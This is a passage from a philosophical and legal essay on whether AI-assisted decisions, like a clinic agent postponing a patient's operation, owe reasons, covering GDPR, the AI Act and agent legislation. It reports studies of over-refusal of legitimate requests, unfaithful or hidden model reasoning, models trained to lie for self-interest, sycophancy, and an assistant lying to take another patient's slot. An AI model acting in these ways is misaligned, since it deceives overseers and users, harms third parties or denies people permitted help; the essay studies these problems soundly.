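If the manager reads the files only after Sam rings, she can still justify the move. It was right because the other patient's hand was in danger, whether or not anyone considered that at the time. She would mislead him only if she said "we decided that you could wait", because nobody did. Organisations already answer for themselves in this way. A manager who started last month can defend something her predecessor did, for reasons she never acted on herself, because she speaks for the clinic and can put things right if Sam has a good objection. A chatbot could recite the same reasons, but if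 Susienka is right, it couldn't endorse them.

The clinic may also have had a more general reason before Sam rang. If its managers decided when they set up the agent that patients who risk permanent damage should go first, the agent applied their reason to Sam, much as a nurse might follow a doctor's standing instructions while the doctor is asleep. The manager can then honestly tell him that this is how the clinic chose to treat people in his position. If nobody set the priorities and the agent picked them up from past bookings, she can offer only the justification she has found since he rang, and she should tell him so.

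The clinic could avoid this problem by having a clerk approve every change, but only if she knew the agent's reasons. Suppose she would have left Sam's date alone, and the agent recommends moving him. Without its reasons, she can't tell whether it has found something she missed or made a mistake. If she follows the recommendation, she can't tell Sam why he has to wait. If she rejects it, the other patient may lose the use of a hand because she didn't know why the agent wanted to move Sam. With the agent's reasons, she can check whether she and the agent disagree about the facts, such as how bad the injury is, or about how much those facts should count. She can then give her own reasons for whatever she decides.

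Coeckelbergh takes a similar view of explainable AI. He thinks a system's explanations should help the human who has to answer, not replace her. She needs enough to pick out what matters to the person asking, but not a complete causal history, which people don't usually give one another either. The clinic can't get this much if the software company built an agent that keeps no record of what it relied on. In that case the company should explain to the clinic why it built the agent that way, even if it owes Sam nothing directly, and the clinic should explain to Sam why it bought such a system.

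## What counts as an answer, and whether a model's stated reasons can be one

Suppose the company built an agent that does keep records, and the manager has them open when Sam calls. She could still tell him several different things, and people would call any of them an explanation.

### Three replies to Sam

Suppose that, in the variant where the agent favours hand operations because they earn more, the managers set it up that way on purpose. It is still right for Sam to wait, because the other patient's hand is in real danger.

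The manager could read to Sam from the log: "A referral came in at 6.40 with a priority score of nine. Yours was two, and your booking was the easiest to move." This is a true causal account, but it doesn't justify moving his booking, because Sam doesn't know whether the scores are fair and the account leaves out why anyone chose them.

She could instead say, "Another patient may lose the use of a hand, and the delay won't do your knee any lasting damage." This is a sound justification, and it would be equally sound if the clinic had moved him by tossing a coin. But the danger to the hand was not why the clinic moved him.

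Or she could admit: "We put hand operations first because they pay better." Now Sam knows the reason the managers acted on. It doesn't justify making him wait, and it is a poor causal account, because it doesn't tell him how the agent came to pick his slot over everyone else's. (The line isn't sharp here. Many philosophers think the reasons people act on are among the causes of what they do, so a complete causal account would include the managers' motive.)

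At a better clinic, one reply could meet all three standards. If the managers had told the agent to prioritize patients at risk of permanent damage, because they thought those patients should go first, the manager could tell Sam this and add that his booking was the easiest to move. The reply "we had to change the schedule" meets none of the standards, even if it satisfies Sam, as an empty reason satisfied people at the photocopier.

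A contractualist can accept the justification about the hand. For Scanlon, whether the clinic may move Sam depends on what people could say for and against principles that permit it, not on the managers' motives. A contractualist would object if the manager passed the hand off as the clinic's motive, because patients can reasonably reject a principle that lets clinics deceive them. The manager can avoid deceiving Sam by telling him why the decision was right without claiming that the clinic made it for that reason.

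Theories of answerability tend to ask for the reason the managers acted on. On Smith's view, people answer for what reflects their judgement, and the judgement behind this decision was about money. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to state one's own reasons truthfully. On either view, a manager who mentions only the hand has not answered for the decision. The implication of Dishaw's view is less clear. He wants Sam and the manager to share an understanding of why the decision was right, and the hand explains that. But the manager would hardly be making an honest attempt to reach that understanding if she hid that the clinic was thinking about its fees.

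Answerability theorists seem to be right about this variant, although the agent's part in the decision still matters. The manager's best answer would defend the decision but disavow the reason for it. She would say that Sam did have to wait, but that the clinic made him wait for a bad reason and will change the agent's priorities.

### Whether a sound justification is enough

If Sam could ask only for a sound justification, it would matter much less whether anyone understood how the agent works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend roughly this position in *Justifiability and AI*, arguing that explaining how a system reaches its decisions is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it ethically.

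In one of their examples, a hospital uses an opaque system to predict when patients will die. An important question is whether patients should hear the prediction at all, and explaining how the system made it won't make the news less disruptive. In another, a system allocates donated organs. One of the main questions is whether the resulting pattern of allocation is fair, and answering it takes moral reasons.

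Babic and colleagues also doubt that the usual techniques explain much. LIME, a popular one, takes one person's result, such as Steve's rejected loan application, and builds a much simpler model that gives the same result for him. The bank can then tell Steve what counted against him in the simple model. But it would need a different simple model for another applicant, much as a straight line can follow a curve closely at one point but not along its whole length. Steve therefore gets a rationalisation of the rejection, and he can't tell whether it describes what happened in the original system.

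They add that people can understand a system perfectly and still not trust it. A simple, open method of allocating organs might be fair in every way except that it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. People who learned about this rule would trust the method less. This is true, but the example is also a good argument for finding out how systems work. Patients with red sports cars would want to know about the rule, and a hospital that gave them only a plausible justification for each allocation could keep it hidden.

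Babic and colleagues compare their view with how appeal courts work in the United States. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, and doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives. This is a sensible way to run appeals, but if the trial judge turned out to have taken a bribe, the person who lost would have a serious complaint even if the written judgment was flawless. Sam's complaint about the fees is a milder version of the same complaint.

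Some defenders of justification go further and argue that it serves every purpose for which people want transparency. They imagine a system with two parts. The first recommends a decision through a process nobody can follow. The second, trained on the relevant subjects, including moral philosophy, produces an argument for the recommendation, which may have nothing to do with how the first part reached it. A person then reads the argument and decides whether to accept the recommendation.

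Suppose a man has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would spoil his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy because she has overlooked this. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly on the basis of his ethnicity, which happens to correlate with what patients like him care about. If the doctor learns only that his ethnicity counted, she may be alarmed and reject good advice, but she will see what she missed if she reads that chemotherapy would take away what he values most.

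The doctor's problem is common, because systems often rely on proxies, and you can know which proxy a system uses without knowing what it stands for. One American system allocated healthcare resources to patients by predicting what their treatment would cost. The predictions were accurate, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs, so the system underestimated their needs. Defenders of justification point out that knowing the system used costs wasn't enough to judge whether it was unfair, since people also had to decide whether resources should go to the sickest. But it surely helped, because they then knew what to check.

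The argument is harder to defend when a system is biased. Suppose a bank rejects a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 and tells him that his score is below 720, but rejects similar white applicants only if their scores are below about 660. Either cutoff would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal comes with a decent justification, and the bias shows up only when someone compares them. Defenders reply that the bank should audit its justifications for consistency, as we do with human officials, whose minds we can't read either. That may help an auditor detect the bias, but the applicant can't detect it because he sees only his own letter.

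This argument assumes that a person reads the justification before the decision takes effect. If she accepts it and acts on it, it becomes her reason for acting. The doctor who recommends palliative care because of what her patient values can truthfully tell him so, whatever happened inside the system. But no one read and accepted a justification before the agent moved Sam. If the clinic's software now writes him one that nobody reads first, he gets a reason that no one has acted on.

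### Explanations that may not exist

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, worries that opaque systems may be unable to give the explanations people most want. She starts with why people want explanations, such as to judge whether a decision was fair or to work out how to get a better one.

We can often explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it. A bank might tell you that it refused you a mortgage because you had no long-term loan history. That may be enough if you only want to know what to change, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, you also need to know why loan history counts. Loan history might be a sign that people repay what they borrow, or it might just be correlated with being well off. Taylor thinks people in cases like this need a reason explanation, which gives the motivation behind a decision.

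Engineers may be unable to find out what made the difference in a complex system, and the system may not have reasons at all, just as a cloud has no reasons for raining. Taylor considers requiring only that an explanation exist in principle, but that wouldn't help people who need to use one. She also thinks a right to explanation would demand far more openness than anyone ever expected from bank managers or actuaries.

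She therefore recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without knowing why it does so. She compares this approach with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists feel.

Her worry is serious if Sam wants a full causal account or the agent's own reasons. But the justification doesn't have to come from the agent, because the danger to the hand is documented in the other patient's records. The managers' reasons for setting up the agent as they did aren't inside it either. Taylor notes that organisations often keep such reasons secret, and that it makes sense to ask for them again once an organisation becomes more open. A clinic can't use its own secrecy as an excuse for not answering, since it could stop being secretive.

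Sam also couldn't use figures on outcomes, like the agent's track record, to find out why he is waiting this time. Taylor herself says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the purposes people wanted explanations for.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks the whole system is what most needs justifying. She writes about government and begins with a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and revoked the visas of those the tool identified. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government didn't show the students any evidence against them or explain how it was using the tool.

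She criticises the popular proposal to tell people in such cases what they would have to change to get a different decision. A system that assesses whether children are at risk at home might tell parents they can keep their child if they stop drinking or move house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and they couldn't question whether moving would make the child any safer. The advice would help them get what they want, but it would also give the state more power over how they live. Such advice might be useless to Sam, because the clinic could truthfully tell him that it wouldn't have moved him if he had small children.

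Most people can't interpret a system's published technical details, so they depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the systems. Pamuk accepts that publishing the details is better than total secrecy, but objects that it moves power to the experts without giving citizens much more of it.

She lists five things that officials could justify: a single decision, the rule behind it, the goal the system pursues, how well its training achieved that goal, and its effects on society. Most explanation techniques deal with the decision or the rule, but she wants officials to concentrate on the other three, which citizens can judge without following the calculations. Officials may appeal to their own party's values, and the public then decides, through questions, debate and sanctions, whether to accept what they say.

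The clinic could apply this by explaining why it lets an agent postpone operations at all, what it told the agent to aim for, how well the agent meets that aim, and which patients wait longest. In the variant with the fees, an honest account of these things would reveal what the manager conceals when she talks only about the hand.

But a student who has lost her visa would presumably still want to know which of her posts caused it. Sam has a similar question, and a defence of the scheduling system answers most of it, but not all. Once the clinic has defended giving priority to patients at risk of permanent damage, the manager only has to add that one of those patients needed Sam's slot.

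### Whether a model's stated reasons are faithful

So far people have given the justifications, but the clinic might let a language model write them. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is natural to read that reasoning as a record of how they reached the answer.

Experiments suggest that this can be a mistake. Researchers can add a cue to a question that pushes a model towards a particular answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models can rationalise such answers without mentioning the cue. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that more capable models gave less faithful reasoning. AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies, but later evidence isn't reassuring either.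 Chua and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to misbehave in narrow ways, and found that the models sometimes wrote out plans to deceive and sometimes gave harmless-sounding reasons instead.

Outsiders often can't see a model's full reasoning because some companies encrypt it or show users only a summary, which may itself be unfaithful. Reading the reasoning can reveal problems, but innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove that there are none.

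The clinic could run a similar test on its own agent. Suppose the agent's message to Sam mentions only the danger to the hand. Engineers could lower the fee for the hand operation, leave the injury as it was, and run the schedule again. If Sam now keeps his slot, the message was unfaithful because it left out the fee's effect on the decision.

### How well models defend what they say

Henselmans and colleagues tested whether a model can defend its reasons under questioning. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer, and separately tested the reasoning each model wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave afterwards. One of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also acted as questioner. It identified the main type of argument in each text and asked the critical questions associated with that type. For an argument from consequences, for example, one such question is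 how likely those consequences are. Two models then judged whether the replies were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

The models did fairly well, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 18 per cent of the scored defences failed on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for two-thirds of the failures, though a formatting problem may have made Llama look worse than it was. In most failures, the model weakened its claims when questioned; outright self-contradiction was rare. Both judges were also among the models tested, and one of them, GPT-5.4, had the lowest failure rate, at 1 per cent. The researchers settled disagreements between the judges by hand.

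For Sam, a more important result is that the justification often relied on a different type of argument from the reasoning. The types matched in only 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. The share of arguments from consequences rose from about 8 per cent in the reasoning to about 16 per cent in the justifications. It is as if the agent had reasoned mostly about what the clinic promised Sam, but then wrote to him only about what would happen to the hand. Some of these mismatches may not mean much, because one model classified all the texts and had to pick a single main argument for each, even though some may have contained several.

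The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most about 0.04 on the same scale. This may be partly because they had more of their own text to draw on when defending the reasoning. But if the difference is real, people who see only the justification get the weaker of the two.

None of the dilemmas involved anyone who could reply, which affects what the scores mean. A model lost marks if it weakened its claim under questioning, but the manager should weaken her claim if Sam raises a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues recognise this and call for tests in which the people affected by a decision take part in the exchange.

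The best models can now also out-argue expert human debaters, so there is less reason to expect people to notice when a system is defending a bad decision. An argument for the wrong decision probably contains a false claim or a bad inference, but the manager may not find it, and Sam is even less likely to.

### Reasons that change with the instructions

The reasons a model gives also depend on who has trained and instructed it. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models a little extra training. One version of each model learned everyday rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from sources such as Reddit discussions. Another learned cynical reversals of those rules. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as one in which an AI assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. Each model had to choose an action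 and give a reason.

Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the reasons by type, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Without extra training or special instructions, LLaMA cited rules and professional boundaries 40 per cent of the time, and moral principles such as honesty another 40 per cent. After training on the reversed rules, it gave self-interested reasons 85 per cent of the time. In one scenario, an employee called Dave was mining cryptocurrency at work. The original model revealed this, giving the reason that honesty is the best policy. The retrained one said he was running a simulation, and justified the lie as protecting his privacy and reputation.

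Instructions had just as large an effect. When the researchers told LLaMA to act on fairness and honesty, all three versions cited moral principles every time. When they gave it the opposite instructions, even the original version gave self-interested reasons 85 per cent of the time. Each of these percentages is based on only about 20 responses. The other two models shifted in the same direction, but about 70 per cent of Qwen's reasons were still moral after the cynical training, and Pixtral often wrote incoherent replies. Larger models may be harder to influence.

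The paper is also inconsistent about which choice was harmful. It introduces keeping the secret as the safe option, but later treats concealment as misaligned. This makes it hard to say how much the decisions got worse, although the change in the reasons is clear enough.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating a model's stated reason like the account an official gives a forum, even if the model produced it after the fact. They borrow the idea from Bovens's definition of accountability, and argue that a forum judges what an actor tells it because it can't observe what went on inside the actor. This could help an auditor, who would know to check the agent's training or instructions if its messages kept mentioning the clinic's reputation.

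It helps Sam less, because a forum also wants to know whether an official is telling the truth. Someone at the clinic could tell the agent to mention only patients' welfare in its messages. The messages would sound better the same day, even if the agent kept ranking patients by fee.

### Whether the answer binds anyone

When the manager tells Sam that patients who risk permanent damage go first, he can hold her to it. If the clinic moves him again next month so that someone can have a bunion removed, he can remind her of what she said. Uwe Peters argued in 2022 that people's stated reasons bind their later conduct, and that AI explanations don't play this role. If so, a person's stated reason can be worth having even if it wasn't quite what moved her at the time, because she may start to live up to it once she has said it.

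Sending Sam a message about permanent damage doesn't change how the agent will rank him next month, unless someone has designed the agent to work that way. The reasons in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment changed as soon as the instructions did. Henselmans and colleagues add that models can defend a verdict well but fail to keep it stable. The same models failed coherence tests like the one with the chemical leak, where rewording a scenario could change the decision.

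The clinic could treat this as an engineering problem by keeping a list of every reason it has given a patient and having its software check each new decision against the list. Such a system might stick to its stated reasons better than the manager, who may forget what she told Sam. But if it failed, Sam would still have to take his complaint to the clinic, since the software can't make amends.

A model's answer can therefore bind the clinic if the clinic adopts it as its own. If the clinic instead warns that automated explanations may be inaccurate and says it accepts no responsibility for them, Sam has received an explanation that nobody vouches for.

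Dishaw's point that people justify themselves partly to hear the response matters here too. Suppose again that Sam's records wrongly describe him as retired, and that he writes back to point out the error. If the chatbot thanks him and nothing changes, the exchange only looked like a conversation. If it can correct his records and run the schedule again, his reply could make a difference. He probably wouldn't get his old slot back, because the hand still comes first. But the clinic might see him in one week instead of three, or ask someone with less to lose to wait in his place.

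If Sam objects instead to how much weight the agent gives to pain, his objection has to reach a person who can change the priorities, because a chatbot shouldn't change them for everyone at one patient's request.

A chatbot could also be too easy to persuade. Language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. A patient who complained hard enough might talk one into giving back his slot, and another patient might lose a hand as a result. Henselmans and colleagues want future tests to reward a model for giving way to a good objection and penalise it for giving way to a bad one. Their own test produced too few concessions to tell the two apart. They searched the models' defences for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", and 96.7 per cent contained none. Until better tests exist, it would be safer for the clinic to let a chatbot correct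 facts but have a person deal with any patient who disputes the decision itself.

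## What the law and developers' rules require

Apart from any moral duty, the clinic may have a legal duty to answer Sam, depending on where he lives. In the European Union, he may have a right to an explanation because a machine moved his operation. In the United States, he would have a clearer right to reasons from a bank that refused him a credit card than from the clinic.

Such rules differ in who must answer, to whom, and what triggers the duty. They also differ in whether they require a causal explanation or a justification, and very few require a justification.

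### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent. They must generally let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human look at it. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

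Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the contract would have cost ten euros a month and CK's credit score was good.

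The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with CK. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the central passage, which entitles people to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Handing over a formula isn't enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help, though Pamuk criticises this kind of advice for leaving the rule itself unquestioned.

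The words "actually applied" call for a faithful causal explanation. In the variant where the agent favours hand operations because they earn more, the clinic would have to tell Sam that fees affected the ranking. Telling him only about the other patient's hand wouldn't be enough. But the clinic wouldn't have to defend ranking patients by fee, so Sam could get a complete answer under the GDPR without hearing any reason why he should wait.

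CK's right was against the credit agency, although the phone operator had turned her away. This makes sense, because only the agency knew how it had assessed her. But the agency couldn't tell her why the operator wouldn't risk ten euros a month on someone with that assessment, and she might reasonably have wanted to question the operator's judgement too.

The clinic might argue that three more weeks of pain isn't a significant enough effect on Sam, though this argument seems weak. It might also say that it can't explain the decision without revealing another patient's records. The Court requires an organisation that makes this claim to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

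The clinic's bigger problem is that the GDPR allows fully automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Unless one of these applied, the clinic shouldn't have let the agent move Sam by itself.

If a clerk had properly reviewed the change first, Article 22 wouldn't apply, and Sam would lose the right to an explanation that comes with it. This is an odd result if Susienka is right that people need a human to stand behind an important decision, because Sam would lose that right just when there was someone who could answer him.

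### Article 86 of the AI Act

The *EU AI Act* partly closes this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Article 86 lets an affected person obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

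Sam would only have to show that he considered the decision's effects harmful, not that the decision was wrong. He would also know to ask the clinic, because the duty falls on it and not on the software company.

It is less clear what the clinic would have to tell him. The "main elements" of the decision could include the danger to the other patient's hand, which justifies the move, or they could be the two priority scores, which explain the move without justifying it. The article requires the deployer to explain the decision, not to show that it was right.

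Sam may not be able to use the article anyway, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public healthcare, and systems that triage emergency patients. A private clinic's program for scheduling planned operations seems to fall outside both categories. Someone refused a bank loan has a better claim, since the list also includes systems that assess creditworthiness.

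It is also somewhat unclear when the right in Article 86 begins to apply. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, simplifies the AI Act and delays parts of it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new law postpones the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so the delay doesn't appear to affect it, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. Another law firm, COBALT, notes that the Act's separate transparency duties in Article 50 also still apply from that date.

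However, the rule that makes a listed system "high-risk" is in the part the EU postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it doesn't yet use any high-risk system and so owes no explanation under Article 86. Until December 2027, or until a court rules on this, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before banks used AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must either give specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, and it may choose which.

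The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the age of an applicant's car was a main factor, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

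But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She is then in the same position as the applicant in Taylor's mortgage example. The American rule requires the lender to give a faithful causal explanation but not a justification, even when the applicant can't guess the justification.

No general federal law gives Sam the same right against a clinic. Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, says the replacement narrows companies' obligations to transparency and limits consumers' rights over automated decisions.

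### Agents that act for users

These rules all concern organisations that make decisions about people. Lawmakers have only begun to consider agents that act for private users, such as the assistant that lied to get Sam an earlier date, causing Ruth to lose her slot.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a discussion draft of a bill on AI agents that act on people's behalf, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let people use agents of their choice. The agents would have to protect users' data, follow users' directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid benefiting at users' expense. Companies couldn't use their terms of service to escape these duties. Warner wrote in the announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026), that agents "must be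 accountable to the people they serve".

Ruth isn't one of the people Sam's assistant serves. If the assistant had taken her slot through a large booking platform, Sam could ask for its records under the draft. The records would show what the assistant did, such as telling the hospital that Sam could no longer walk, but they wouldn't have to show why it did so.

Ruth would have no right to the records. The draft lets users, platforms and agents file complaints with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Ruth might count as a user if she had an account on the same platform, but she would have to show that the assistant had broken the Act. The assistant's duties under the Act protect only the person it acts for, apart from a general requirement to act with ordinary care. The draft also sets up a group of agencies to propose ways of preventing agents' fraud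 or mistakes from harming businesses and the government, but the group's task doesn't cover harm to people like Ruth.

The draft contains one duty to give reasons. A platform that shuts out an agent on privacy or security grounds must send the agent's provider a notice containing its "rationale". The provider then has a provisional 14 days to fix the problem, and can also appeal to the FTC, which may overturn an arbitrary denial. This is closer to a right to a justification than anything CK or an American loan applicant gets, but it belongs to the agent's provider, which is usually a company.

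Warner then introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes much the same duties to users in the introduced bill, but adds that it doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues worry mainly about agents that secretly serve the companies behind them. For example, a travel agent program might book an expensive hotel that pays the program's developer a commission, and never show the user cheaper ones. They use the law of agency as a template and propose that developers and deployers owe users a duty of loyalty. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, avoid steering users against their interests, and use users'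 data only for the task unless users consent to more. They would also need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The brief places these duties on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It also notes that disclosure has limits, because users may lack the time or knowledge to use it.

Loyalty to users does little for third parties and could make things worse for them. An assistant that is perfectly loyal to Sam has more reason to take Ruth's slot than one that is loyal to nobody. The brief also proposes that hospitals, banks and shops should be able to check whom an agent acts for, who deployed it and what it may do. These checks would leave a record that could help Ruth find out whom to ask for an explanation, though they wouldn't give her one.

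### When a model declines

AI developers also write rules for their models, including rules about what a model should tell a user when it won't do what she asks.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude requires Claude to be open when it declines a request. Claude shouldn't deliberately do worse work while pretending to do its best, but it doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining. Even if a business that uses Claude has restricted what Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

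The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec set similar rules. They also forbid passing off deliberately poor work as the model's best. In clear-cut cases, the model should briefly say that it can't help. It shouldn't cite a specific rule, because it may have misread what the user wants. In less clear cases, OpenAI suggests that explaining the rule can help the user rephrase her request.

Under both documents, a model has to say that it is declining but needn't always say why. Both companies revise these documents, so the details may change.

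Lazar reports that, while preparing a study, he asked two AI agents to help him find people who had sought advice online about getting around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused. Claude was also reluctant, but it explained why, and his answers to its concerns reassured it. This is only one person's experience, but it shows how a user who is given a reason can respond to it.

In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. Some rules were fair, and the researchers expected a good model to refuse to help break them. In the other cases, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule itself was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user,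 for example, was a journalist trying to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The researchers filtered out cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule.

The researchers then collected responses from 18 model versions in seven families, and another model classified the responses without information about which model had written each one. The models refused 75.4 per cent of requests about bad rules. Many of these requests called for information that could be dangerous if other people had it, but the models still refused 59.6 per cent of the requests that did not.

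The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, helping with 24.6 per cent of requests about bad rules and 4.2 per cent of those about fair ones. Individual models varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with about 8 to 11 per cent of requests about bad rules, while xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent. But Grok 4 also helped with a third of the requests to break fair rules, so it was mostly just more permissive. Pattison and colleagues think Claude and Gemini did best, though no model combined a high rate of help against bad rules with a low rate against fair ones.

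The models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in more than half of their refusals, although human reviewers thought the classifying model had been too generous in counting these discussions. For example, a tenant might ask how to get around a landlord's rule against children. A model that agrees the rule is unjust but declines to help has taken her objection seriously, but it hasn't yet given her a reason for declining.

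Lazar suspects that training models to obey their own rules has the side effect of making them insist on everyone else's too. That may be part of the explanation, but some caution is sensible because a model has only the user's word that the rule is unjust. The classifying model labelled about 70 per cent of the unhelpful responses as citing some separate harm, such as legal trouble for the user, but the researchers think this figure is too high.

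The study doesn't show how well the models follow their developers' rules about declining, because the researchers didn't record whether responses made clear that the model was declining or gave a reason. Many responses offered sympathy or suggested legal alternatives without providing the help the user had asked for. Such a response would break both companies' rules if it hid the fact that the model was declining.

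### What would survive perfect accuracy

| Rule | Who must answer | To whom | Trigger | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and C-203/22 | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person it affects | A request, after a significant decision without real human involvement | A faithful causal explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person the decision affects | A request, after a decision that relies on a listed high-risk system and that the person considers harmful | The system's role and the decision's main elements, with no duty to justify them |
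| US credit rules | The lender | The applicant | A refusal | The main factors actually used, which is a causal explanation |
| AI AGENT Act draft: records | The agent | Its user | A request | A record of actions, with no reasons |
| AI AGENT Act draft: access | The platform | The agent's provider | Denial of access on privacy or security grounds | A rationale, which is close to a justification |
| HAI proposal | Developers and deployers | The user | A commercial tie that could influence the agent | Disclosure of the tie, with no reasons for particular actions |
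| Anthropic's constitution | Claude | The user | Declining a request | Openness about declining; reasons are optional |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | The user | Declining a request | A clear refusal; reasons are sometimes useful |

A legislature can give people a right to an explanation simply because it expects them to use explanations to catch mistakes, without believing that anyone morally owes them one. But the GDPR and the American credit rules both create directed duties by Jonker's test of who should get redress, since they allow individuals to claim compensation for breaches. Article 86 of the AI Act is less clear, because the Act calls the explanation a right but relies mainly on public authorities for enforcement.

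Congress added the American credit notices to a law against discrimination, hoping that they would deter biased lenders, expose mistakes and teach applicants how to qualify next time. In the imaginary case where everyone knows that a lender is never biased or mistaken, only the last of these purposes would remain.

The ruling in CK's case would also lose part of its purpose, because people have little reason to challenge a decision they know is right. But the Court wants people to understand decisions as well as challenge them, and CK might still want to know what to change before applying for another contract.

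Article 86 comes closest to the idea that people are owed reasons even for correct decisions, because it applies when a decision harms someone, whether or not the decision was wrong. It also entitles people to learn what part the system played, so Sam would find out whether anyone at the clinic had thought about his case. Grant and colleagues think it matters whether someone did, even when the system never makes a mistake.

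The proposals for users' agents mostly guard against agents that make mistakes or serve someone other than the user. If everyone knew that an agent was competent and loyal, its user would have little need to check its developer's commercial ties, but he would still need a record of what it had bought or promised in his name. The platform's notice would still be useful, because a provider can't fix a security problem until it knows what the problem is.

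Even a model that never refused wrongly would have to say that it was refusing. If it declined to forge a reference for a tenant, she would need to know that she didn't have the reference. The case for telling her why would be weaker, at least on OpenAI's grounds, because she would have no misunderstanding to clear up.
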